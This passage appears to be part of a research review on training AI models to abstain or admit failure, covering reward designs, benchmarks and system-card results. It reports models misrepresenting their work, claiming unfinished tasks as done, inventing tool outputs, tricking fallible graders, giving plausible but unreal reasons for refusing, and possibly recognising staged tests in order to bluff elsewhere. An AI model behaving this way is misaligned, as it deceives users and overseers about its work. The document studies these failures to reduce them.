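A second model, the verifier, marks the trained model's explanation as correct or incorrect. Each unanswerable question comes with a reference explanation written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The verifier's prompt contains a statement that the problem is unanswerable, a request for the main reason, and the reference as the correct answer. The verifier was strict. On a sample of 174 explanations for the mathematical questions, it rejected 94 that OpenAI's stronger o4-mini accepted, and accepted only 2 that o4-mini rejected.

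If a group of four responses to an unanswerable question contains two guesses, one bare "I don't know" and one refusal that correctly explains what is missing, the average reward is 0.325. The bare refusal, at 0.3, is slightly below average, so it becomes less likely. If no response in the group had explained what was missing, a bare refusal would have been well above average. The pressure to explain therefore appears only once the model sometimes explains correctly.

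The reward also changes when refusing is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable, $p$ the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, and $c$ the chance that the model's explanation would pass. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

$$q(0.3 + 0.7c) > (1-q)(1+p)$$

With $p = 0.5$, a model that can never explain the gap should abstain only if $q$ is above 83%, but the threshold falls to 60% for a model that can always explain it.

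Liang and colleagues tested the result on about 2,900 questions, with o4-mini judging the explanations. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, the starting point | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
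| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with five examples in the prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

The rise from 0.6% to 55.1% is large, but five examples in the prompt are enough to take the untrained model to 44.4%. Abstain-R1 beats the two DeepSeek models, which are now old, because it refuses more often. When DeepSeek-R1 did refuse, it gave the right explanation 89% of the time, compared with 81% for Abstain-R1. Most of the test references also came from the same procedure as the training examples, which probably helped the trained model.

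Ablations, which removed one part of the training at a time, suggest that the explanation reward did rather little by itself. Without it, the model still explained 50.2% of the unanswerable questions correctly, about 5 points fewer. More than half of that drop came from refusing less often, since the share of refusals with a correct explanation fell only from 81% to 78%. When the researchers kept the full reward but skipped the written examples, the model refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly. So the model learned to explain mainly from the examples, and the reward refined that ability.

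### Reason labels for a household robot

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, extended the question to embodied question answering, where an agent answers from what it has seen while moving through a building. They asked 50 people to write questions about videos of indoor scenes, and 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked the context needed for an answer. From these they derived five reasons for abstaining, then wrote 1,636 unanswerable questions to fit those reasons and paired them with 1,636 answerable ones. The table shows how often each model, or a person, abstained on the unanswerable questions.

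| Reason | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | Who put the vase on the table? | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| Needs physical action | What is inside the closed box? | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| False premise | What is the teddy bear made of? (There is none.) | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Matter of preference | Is the painting beautiful? | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
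| Unclear reference | What is on the white cabinet? (There are several.) | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |

These models date from 2025, so the differences between the rows matter more than the absolute scores. An overall abstention score would hide that Gemini 2.5 Pro detected most cases of missing information but almost no unclear references.

One of the prompts lists the five reasons and tells the model to pick a label when it abstains. The label doesn't affect the score, however, because the judge, GPT-4o, decides only whether the response is an abstention. A model that abstains for the wrong reason therefore gets full credit. Annotators did mark the video frames that show why each question has no answer, and a stricter grader could use these. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) does score the reason in part, by counting refusals based on the evidence separately from other refusals.

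Asking for a label didn't make the models better at deciding when to abstain. With no special prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 28.6% of the questions that called for it and was right about whether to abstain 60.0% of the time. These figures were 75.9% and 59.1% with a short prompt saying that abstention might be appropriate, and 61.9% and 60.4% with the prompt that included the five labels. Both prompts made the model abstain more on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones.

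Fine-tuned models did much better, with 86.5% of the decisions correct, but they had learned which wordings tend to go with abstention. A question beginning with "who", for example, is a good sign that information is missing. Accuracy was still 85.9% when Wu and colleagues randomised the images and 86.5% when they trained on the text alone. A grader that checked the label might not have caught this reliance on wording, because in this dataset the wording often indicates the reason too.

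### Rewarding a good clarifying question

A model can also name what is missing by asking for it. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, studied questions about images where the picture and the question are both clear but the answer depends on something outside the picture. A user driving in the left lane asks whether this is allowed, and the answer depends on the country. Their system has one component that decides whether to ask, another that writes the question and a third that answers. They trained the component that writes the question with GRPO, on just 186 examples, using a reward with five parts:

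| What the clarifying question should do | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| End in a question mark and stay under 50 words | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Use wording and keywords that fit the type of missing context | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Draw a reply that changes the final answer | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Avoid merely rephrasing the user's question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Resemble a reference question, as rated by GPT-4o | +1 | 0 |

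The reward for changing the answer is the most interesting part, because it tests a clarifying question by its effect on the answer rather than by how it sounds. If the model asks for the country, receives it and gives the same answer as before, either the country didn't matter or the model didn't use it.

On ClearVQA, a set of ambiguous visual questions that the researchers didn't train on, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 8.3% correctly with prompting alone. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 16.5%, and GRPO to 34.5%. On questions from VizWiz, the figures were 22.5%, 30.5% and 37.5%. GPT-4o played the user and judged the answers. A real user may not reply to a clarifying question, or may not know the answer to it.

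For the ablation, Cao and colleagues trained a smaller model, InternVL3-2B, with parts of the reward missing. They report average rewards, which appear to correspond to these success rates. With all five parts, the reply changed the answer for about 69% of the clarifying questions. This fell to about 56% without the reward for changing the answer, 53% without the keyword reward, and 51% without the penalty for rephrasing. With only the format and reference parts left, it was 50%, so resemblance to a good question was evidently not enough. The test set has only about 40 questions, so the order of the middle figures means little, but the drop from 69% is large in every case. The researchers never removed the reference reward on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

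A clarifying question can change the model's answer without improving it. In the driving example, the trained model asked whether the road was one-way or two-way. The simulated user said two-way, and the model answered that driving there was not allowed. The untrained model had said it was allowed. Under the stated rule, a change like this earns the full 0.5, even though the model never asked about the country. Rewarding the question only when the user's reply makes the answer correct would be stricter, and possible wherever the developer knows the true context.

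### Whether users respond to the reason

The argument from remedies assumes that people behave differently when they hear different reasons. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In an online experiment, 599 adults in the United States each rated 18 responses to general questions on topics such as health and law. Some responses were true and some deliberately false. Participants in one group saw no refusals, those in two groups saw two, and those in the other two saw four. Of the two groups that saw the same number of refusals, one was told only that the system was unable to answer. The other was also given a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

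Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals. When there were four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been chance. Which of the two reasons people saw made no difference. Even with a reason, people were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly between the five groups.

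The experiment provides little evidence about whether giving a reason helps users fix the problem. The researchers measured ratings, not behaviour, and they wrote every response in advance, so participants couldn't supply what was missing and try again. Neither reason suggested anything users could do, since "I found conflicting information" wouldn't prompt anyone to take a better photo. Users who hear "the print is too small" may plausibly take a close-up, but the experiment didn't test this. It does suggest that developers shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings to identify correct reasons, since people who can't check a reason seem to like any reason about equally.

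### Plausible reasons that did no work

A judge can only assess what the model writes. Suppose a model refuses to read a medicine label in a photo because the question resembles others it learned to refuse, but says "the print is too small." If that sounds believable, the judge may accept it, and the reward then trains the model to give believable reasons for refusing even when they aren't the real ones.

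Language models sometimes give reasons that played no part in their choice or are false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave open models a question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile, then asked which candidate the model had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain what the model said was missing.

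He then took true complaints and supplied the missing fact. In one case Llama-3.1-8B had rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when he added a sentence giving a year of death, but not when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In his main comparison, with three models, he looked at the cases where only one of the two sentences made the model switch. The missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But he found no clear effect of this kind with three other models, or with the original three when there were six candidates instead of four. His strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when he added it to the profile the model had complained about than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. The models were choosing between candidates, not abstaining,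 so these figures may not apply to refusals.

The weakest of several possible replies is that the cause may not matter to the user. If the photo really is blurred, saying so gets the user to take a better one, whatever made the model refuse. This reply works only for claims about the input, which a grader can check against the photo. "I can't resolve print this small" is a claim about the model, and it is true only if the model really can't resolve the print.

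Developers can also replace the judge with a simple check for the known flaw in each example. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) does this for a task in which the model has to locate an object from a description. Its examples come from FineCops-Ref, a dataset whose creators made impossible descriptions by altering a detail of a true one, for example by changing "in front of" to "behind". In the second stage of training, a correct refusal earns 0.2, plus 0.5 if the explanation contains the altered detail and 0.3 if it contains the original one. Persuasive wording cannot earn the extra points without the right details. However, the altered detail is already in the user's description, so a model that refuses and repeats the description earns 0.7 without looking at the image. Only the last 0.3 depends on information from the image, and a model could often guess that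 "behind" had replaced "in front of". *Learning to Refuse* (2025) uses a similar idea for video, rewarding the model for reconstructing the question the user probably meant to ask.

The most convincing reply is to supply what the refusal names as missing. If the stated reason is that the print is too small, the grader can enlarge that part of the photo and ask again. A correct reading on the second attempt supports the stated reason, and another failure counts against it. The test needs a control, such as an equally large crop of a different part of the label, because any change to the input may alter the answer, as Rastogi's results show. It also requires at least one extra response per refusal, so a developer might test only a sample of refusals.

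### Gaps in the question and gaps in the model

A more basic limitation is that most of these datasets label what is missing from the input. Nobody can find the value of $x^2 + y$ without $y$, say what a missing teddy bear is made of, or work out the law in an unnamed country from a photo of a road. The correct reason for refusing is the same for every model, so the developer can write it down once. When a photo contains small print, the correct reason depends on the model, and the photo looks fine to the person labelling it.

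Under the Abstain-R1 reward, such a photo would count as answerable. "I can't make out print this small" would earn −1 and an invented dose would earn 0, so the model would score higher by inventing one, however badly it reads small print. The threshold formula gives the same result, because when $q$ is zero, abstaining never scores better than answering, even if $p$ is also zero. Wu and colleagues mention details that are "too small", but put them in the same category as details that are hidden or out of view.

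Labels for gaps in the input are still useful. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 38% of the questions in VizWiz, which blind people asked about their own photos, had no reliable answer because of problems such as blur, darkness or a hidden object. A model that named these problems correctly would help many people, even if it could not identify its own limits.

Practice in naming gaps in a question would be more useful if it also taught a model to notice its own gaps, but the evidence that it does is weak. Liang and colleagues tested Abstain-R1 on three kinds of unanswerable question that were not in its training. Refusals rose by 24.8 percentage points on lesser-known facts and by 5.8 points on South Indian classical music, and fell by 0.4 points on standard exam subjects. They did not check the explanations on these sets, so the results cover only refusing, which is easier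 to learn than giving the right reason.

Developers can also label the model's own gaps by testing it. They can take photos that people can read and keep those where the model repeatedly gets the dose wrong from the full image but right from an enlarged crop. For these, "the print is too small for me" is the correct reason. Enlarging an out-of-focus photo won't help, so the test separates two cases that may look alike to the model. Developers would need to renew the labels as the model improves, for the same reason that labelling what a model didn't know only once worked badly in *TruthRL*. A text-only model needs no test, because the developer knows before training that "I can't receive images" is true, whether or not the user tried to attach a photo.

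## The view that models should be rewarded for admitting failure on impossible tasks

Some developers make certain tasks impossible on purpose, mix them in with ordinary tasks, and reward the model for admitting that it can't do them. For example, a developer who deletes the photo of a medicine label from a training example knows that the model can't read the dose, so they don't need to test the encoder or judge whether an excuse sounds plausible.

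The prompt might be "What dose is printed on this packet?" with the photo removed. A response that points out the missing photo scores 1, and any dose scores 0, even if it happens to match the photo. The same question is also used in training with its photo, where only the right dose scores 1. Because both versions have the same wording, the model can't learn from the wording when to refuse, as the fine-tuned models in Wu and colleagues' household study did.

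The model has to admit the problem occasionally before a reward can make it do so more often. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to the prompt without a photo, and seven invent a dose while one admits the photo is missing. The average reward is 0.125, which gives the admission an advantage of +2.65 and each invented dose an advantage of −0.38. The model learns nothing from a group with no admissions. But a model that admits the problem 13% of the time will do so at least once in about two thirds of groups this size, so training can start from a fairly dishonest model.

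### Tasks that a text-only model can't do

Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, set out which tasks are impossible for a language model. They call a task infeasible if it requires skills beyond the model's capabilities, and they consider only models that read and write text and have no tools. The last column of the table is not part of their scheme.

| Category | Example | What would make it feasible |
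|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Changing a car tyre | A robot |
| Virtual interaction | Booking a flight | A browser and a means of payment |
| Non-text input or output | Translating the speech in a video | A model that takes audio or video |
| Self-awareness | Describing a time it surprised people | Unclear |

Only the category of non-text input or output concerns perception. It covers cases such as a user asking a text-only model to read a label. Virtual interaction includes questions about recent events, which the model would have to search the web to answer, so it combines missing facts with missing abilities. Self-awareness fits badly with the rest because whether a model has it is a philosophical question, not something a trainer can arrange. The labels also depend on the system. Many current models can take images and use a browser, and training them to refuse everything in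 the table would teach them to deny abilities they have.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write about 1,900 infeasible tasks and 1,850 feasible ones. They then asked several models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each task was feasible, without attempting it. In random pairs of one feasible and one infeasible task, GPT-4 rated the feasible one higher about 97% of the time, and the much weaker LLaMA2-70b-chat did so about 93% of the time. But when models were simply given infeasible instructions from another dataset, they often attempted them. GPT-4o refused 58.5% of these instructions and LLaMA2-7b-chat 21%. The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it suggests that these models could often recognise an impossible task but had not learned to act on it, which is when a reward for admitting failure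 should help most.

They then tried to teach refusal by supervised fine-tuning, using a public set of instructions with written responses. The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7b. The last column gives GPT-4o's comparison of the model's responses to ordinary instructions with those of LLaMA2-7b-chat.

| Change to the training data | Refused infeasible tasks | Refused feasible tasks | Preferred to LLaMA2-7b-chat |
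|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
| Refusals replace the responses to random tasks | 14.0% | 18.4% | 29.6% |
| New infeasible tasks, with refusals, added | 17.5% | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| Refusals replace the responses to tasks identified as infeasible | 73.5% | 8.1% | 44.3% |

Adding new impossible tasks barely helped. About 7.5% of the original examples were already infeasible tasks whose responses went along with the request, and the model kept learning from them. Replacing those responses worked far better. A developer who adds impossible tasks to reinforcement learning could run into the same problem if other graders still reward pretending. Replacing the responses also made the model less helpful overall. The researchers detected refusals by looking for keywords such as apologies, so they did not measure whether the model gave the right reason.

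### KnowRL: letting the model judge what it can do

Writing impossible tasks by hand takes effort, and the right tasks differ between models. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, had the model produce them instead. In each round, the model proposes tasks that it believes are feasible or infeasible, guided by three examples from a checked set of 100. It then judges each proposed task eight times, labelling it "feasible" or "infeasible". The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority:

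$$r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i = \text{majority label}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_i$ is the $i$-th judgement and $k = 8$. If six of the eight judgements are "infeasible", the reward is 0.75. If all eight are "infeasible", the reward is 1, even if the model could do the task. The method therefore rewards a model for being consistent about its limits, whether or not it is right about them, and gives up the main advantage of a deliberately impossible task, which is that the trainer knows the task cannot be done.

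After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B confirmed its own earlier labels 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 48.3% of the time, up from 39.2%. Because the training rewarded something close to this measure, SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, is a better test. On 1,000 of its questions, Llama's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1 to 63.1, and Qwen's rose from 62.2 to 68.3. Some of the added consistency therefore probably reflected better accuracy. It is less clear how the reward achieved this. Kale and Dhami list a temperature of 0 for the repeated judgements, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's output. Eight judgements of the same task should then be almost identical, leaving the reward little disagreement to penalise.

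The researchers removed tasks containing words such as "image" or "video" because the models had learned during training that certain keywords led to easy agreement. They also said the models were already well aware of being text-only before training. The filter leaves perception out of the experiment, and the published examples of "infeasible" tasks aren't about incapacity either. Llama's was to establish the exact cause of a mass extinction with irrefutable evidence, which no observer could do. Qwen's was to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model could do that but should not, so the training may have rewarded it for calling a safety refusal an inability.

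### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure

The best-known use of deliberately impossible tasks is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's training and safety tests. It treats the problem as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it hadn't. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning can teach this because a model that tricks a fallible grader gets a high reward.

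OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. There were three kinds of environment:

- Coding tasks had an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network or hardware access, or were too large for it to finish.
- Tasks that needed a tool, such as a web browser, came with the tool disabled or returning error codes.
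- Some requests lacked important content, such as the image that the user was asking about.

Trainers can be more certain that a task is impossible when its image has been deleted than when it seems too large to finish, because a better model may finish a task that is too large for the current one. OpenAI does not give the size of the reward or the share of training tasks that were impossible.

Four tests compared the result with o3. One used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the images removed. Of the four, only AbstentionBench, which Pan and colleagues used to test TIAR, is scored so that higher is better.

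| Test | What it measures | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | Deceptive responses | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| CharXiv with images removed | Deceptive responses | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench | Share of the questions it should decline that it did decline | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Failures fell by 90% on the missing images (from 0.87 to 0.09), 82% on browsing and 64% on coding, where deception fell for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. But these three tests, which showed the largest gains, closely resemble the training environments. On AbstentionBench, which has a much wider range of unanswerable questions, the share of missed refusals fell by 16%, from 0.56 to 0.47.

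Results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, support the same conclusion. Without web access, o3 got 54% right and 46% wrong, so it almost never declined. gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, so it declined about 5% of the time. A model that had learned a general habit of admitting what it can't do should have declined more often. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 26% wrong, compared with 75% for its predecessor, o4-mini. However, OpenAI describes the training on impossible tasks only for the larger model, and OpenAI also worked separately on reducing factual errors. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the impossible tasks, since GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

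### Why GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reported a much worse result on missing images. It again used CharXiv questions with the images removed, but this time measured whether the model attempted an answer. On prompts with strict output requirements, GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

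OpenAI attributes part of the rise to the output requirements. Some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", which a model breaks if it says the image is missing. GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose on prompts with lenient requirements, from 34.1% to 54%. That increase of about 20 percentage points compares with 54.5 points under strict requirements. Format had made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so the newer model was both more likely to answer without an image and much more affected by the format.

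OpenAI counted deceptive responses for GPT-5 and attempted answers for the later models. The two measures may differ considerably, so these figures shouldn't be read as a steady decline from GPT-5's 9%. The other results for GPT-5.2 were mixed. Compared with GPT-5.1, its rate of deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in ordinary use, barely changed with broken browsing tools (9.4% to 9.1%), and rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on the impossible coding tasks. OpenAI regards some of the coding failures as arguably harmless. When the task didn't match the code provided, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch, which was a real attempt to help rather than a false claim of success.

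The conflict over format is likely to matter in practice. For example, a pharmacy's app might send photos of labels to a model with the instruction to reply with only the number of milligrams. If an upload fails and the model replies "500", the app stores the number and nobody sees that the photo was missing. If the model instead explains that it received no photo, the app may crash, but someone will notice.

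If a bare number earns a reward of $f$ for obeying the format, and admitting that the photo is missing earns $h$, training favours the admission only if $h$ is larger than $f$. If the impossible tasks in training never demand a strict format, the model gets no direct practice in resolving this conflict, and it may either follow the format or admit the failure. Developers can include impossible tasks that do demand a strict format. They can also avoid the conflict by permitting a reserved reply such as "none" wherever a prompt asks for a number.

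OpenAI describes its safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5, so it probably still trained the model on impossible tasks. If so, the reversal shows that other parts of training can undo what a model has learned about even the simplest kind of missing evidence. Developers would need to retest the effects of such training on each new model, using several output formats.

### Missing inputs and broken tools in 2026

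Developers have since changed how they test for this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports how often the model was deceptive in conversations that represent ordinary use. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final response. This better shows how often users encounter deception, but it could easily miss failures in rare situations. GPT-5.2, for example, had become much less deceptive in ordinary use but worse at admitting that an image was missing. The GPT-5.4 card also reports that, on a medical benchmark, the new model asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information might be missing.

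OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes another test with a staged obstacle. Models received a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable, and OpenAI counted how often their final messages failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. It also misrepresented its work four times as often on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the improvement came from the model itself.

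Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, on prompts that lack some context and prompts that assume a capability the model doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the model's system card, it scored 93.8% on missing context and 84.8% on missing capabilities, where the previous bests were 80.8% and 61.8%. Earlier models had often invented the output of tools they didn't have, as if they had run a command or queried a database. Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. The models were better at noticing that something was missing from the prompt than at noticing that they lacked an ability. The missing abilities in these examples are tools, and a model can check which tools it has by reading a list, but it has no list of the details that its image encoder drops.

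A model can get better at admitting that an input is missing without becoming more cautious about facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. Yet when it answers factual questions from memory, it abstains less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. This suggests that admitting a missing input and admitting a missing fact are different skills.

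Another weakness of staged tasks is that a capable model may recognise them. OpenAI examined GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it would be graded. These were especially common in a test built from extremely hard computer security problems, where the model mostly seemed to be considering whether the task was impossible on purpose. A model that can spot a staged task could learn to admit failure there and bluff elsewhere. OpenAI does not report that Astra did this, but the possibility makes good results on staged tasks less reassuring. The same test also shows that it is hard to be sure a task is beyond a model. OpenAI had picked the hardest problems available, and Astra still solved 1.3% of them legitimately.

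### From a missing photo to small print

A deleted photo suits this method because a developer can delete thousands of photos automatically and know that every admission is true. Small print is much harder to use because it has to be legible to a person but too small for the model, so the developer has to know how small the model can read.

Part of that limit is easy to calculate. Many vision-language models shrink large photos before the encoder processes them. Suppose the digits on a label are 12 pixels high in a photo 4,000 pixels wide, and the system shrinks the photo to a width of 1,000. The digits are now 3 pixels high, too small for the model to reliably tell a 5 from a 6, although a person looking at the original could read them easily. In such cases a developer can be nearly as certain that "the print is too small for me" is true as that a model cannot see a deleted photo.

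Some detail survives when the image is shrunk but is lost inside the encoder, and the developer can detect that loss only by testing whether the model fails. A few failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. If a model misreads a label in all eight attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, using the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in a row, the upper limit is about 3%. A model may also guess the usual dose correctly without being able to read the label, which makes the results harder to interpret.

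Practice with missing photos may not teach a model to admit when it can't read small print, so it may be a poor substitute for small-print examples, which are hard to construct. When the photo is missing, the model receives no image data, and when a tool breaks, it often receives an error code. With small print, it receives an ordinary image and no sign that anything is wrong. A model trained only on deleted photos could learn the rule "admit it when there is no image" or the rule "admit it when I can't make out the detail". Both earn full marks in training, and the first is simpler. The training could even make the model less likely to admit that it can't read small print, because a model that has only seen unanswerable questions without images may learn to answer whenever there is one.

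OpenAI's and Anthropic's results offer only indirect evidence. The small gain on AbstentionBench and the drop in abstention from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 suggest that honesty about missing inputs carries over weakly to other gaps. But none of these tests uses a photo with detail too fine for the encoder, so they don't show whether the training carries over to small print. Researchers could settle this by training a model only on tasks with deleted photos, then testing it on labels with small print and on close-ups of the same labels. If the training carries over, the model should admit failure more often on the small print without refusing more of the close-ups.

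## The view that confidence and better perception should be rewarded instead

A model that can't quite read the dose on a medicine label can answer "50 mg" with a stated confidence of 60% rather than refuse, which leaves the decision to the user. Alternatively, developers can focus on training the model to read the label. Neither approach rewards refusals, so developers who use them don't have to decide which refusals to reward more.

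### Scoring a stated confidence

If a grader scores stated confidence, the score has to make honesty pay. A common choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score works as a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose the model's reading of "50 mg" has a 60% chance of being right:

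| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If a model states confidence $q$ and its true chance of being right is $p$, its expected penalty is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The choice of $q$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$, so honestly reporting $p$ always gives the lowest expected penalty.

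Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, has no penalty at all, which beats 0.24 for an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, warn that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration invite this trick. They close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

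Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. They proved that other scores that favour honesty also work, provided that their penalties are bounded and correctness carries enough weight. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Under that score, a reading given with an honest confidence of 60% has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a nonsense answer given with zero confidence gets 0.

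This reward is related to the threshold rule for abstaining. It equals twice the average score the model would get if the grader drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and scored the answer only if $q$ was above $t$, giving $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. It therefore trains the model for every threshold at once, rather than for a single threshold as a ternary reward does. Mohamadi and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results by training a separate model for each penalty.

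Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs from the accompanying text, each for a third of the questions. They then measured expected calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Telling the model trained for correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other question sets, the error was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.40 before training. That is a large improvement, but the model's confidence was still off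 by 21 percentage points on average, which makes it not very trustworthy.

A well-calibrated model can also be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gets 62% of questions right and always states 62% confidence has a calibration error of zero. On HotpotQA, the trained model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

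If the model that guesses the usual dose without reading the label is right 80% of the time, it can honestly state 80% confidence and earn as much as a model that reads the print badly but is right equally often. The Brier score rewards the guesser for reporting how often it is wrong, but not for reporting that it can't see the print.

### Confidence in what was seen

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to describe the image and state their confidence in the description, then reason towards an answer and state their confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower number. If a model is 20% confident in what it saw and 90% confident in its reasoning, its overall confidence is about 33%, whereas an ordinary average would be 55%.

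The overall figure can be scored against the answer, but nobody has labelled whether each description is right, so the researchers estimate this from the model itself. They hide a random 80% of the image and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depended on the image. They also measure how undecided the model was between possible words, since a model can use the image and still be unsure between two readings. A description scores high if it depends strongly on the image and the model was sure of its wording. The researchers rescale this score to between 0 and 1, and training rewards the model for stating a visual confidence close to it.

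They compared this with Damani and colleagues' reward on 13 sets of questions about images, using Qwen3-VL-4B. The calibration error was 0.421 before training, 0.167 with the single-confidence reward and 0.098 with the full method. Asking for two numbers without scoring the visual one achieved almost nothing (0.164). The clearest test removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, and recorded the model's average confidence:

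| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| Single-confidence reward | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

A model trained with a single confidence score was still more than 50% confident about diagrams it had never received. Scoring visual confidence mostly fixed this, but a model that receives no diagram should say so rather than answer with 22% confidence.

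Small print is harder, because the visual score averages over the whole description. If the model correctly describes a white box with a blue stripe but invents the dose, the score may still be high because most of the words depend on the image. The researchers partly address this by increasing the penalty on words with low visual certainty when the answer is wrong. The score is also relative, because rescaling compares each description with the others in its training batch. A typical description gets about 0.5 whether the batch is easy or hard, so the score alone can't be read as the probability that the model saw correctly. When the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to judge 1,500 descriptions, the score ranked a correct one above an incorrect one about 75% of the time.

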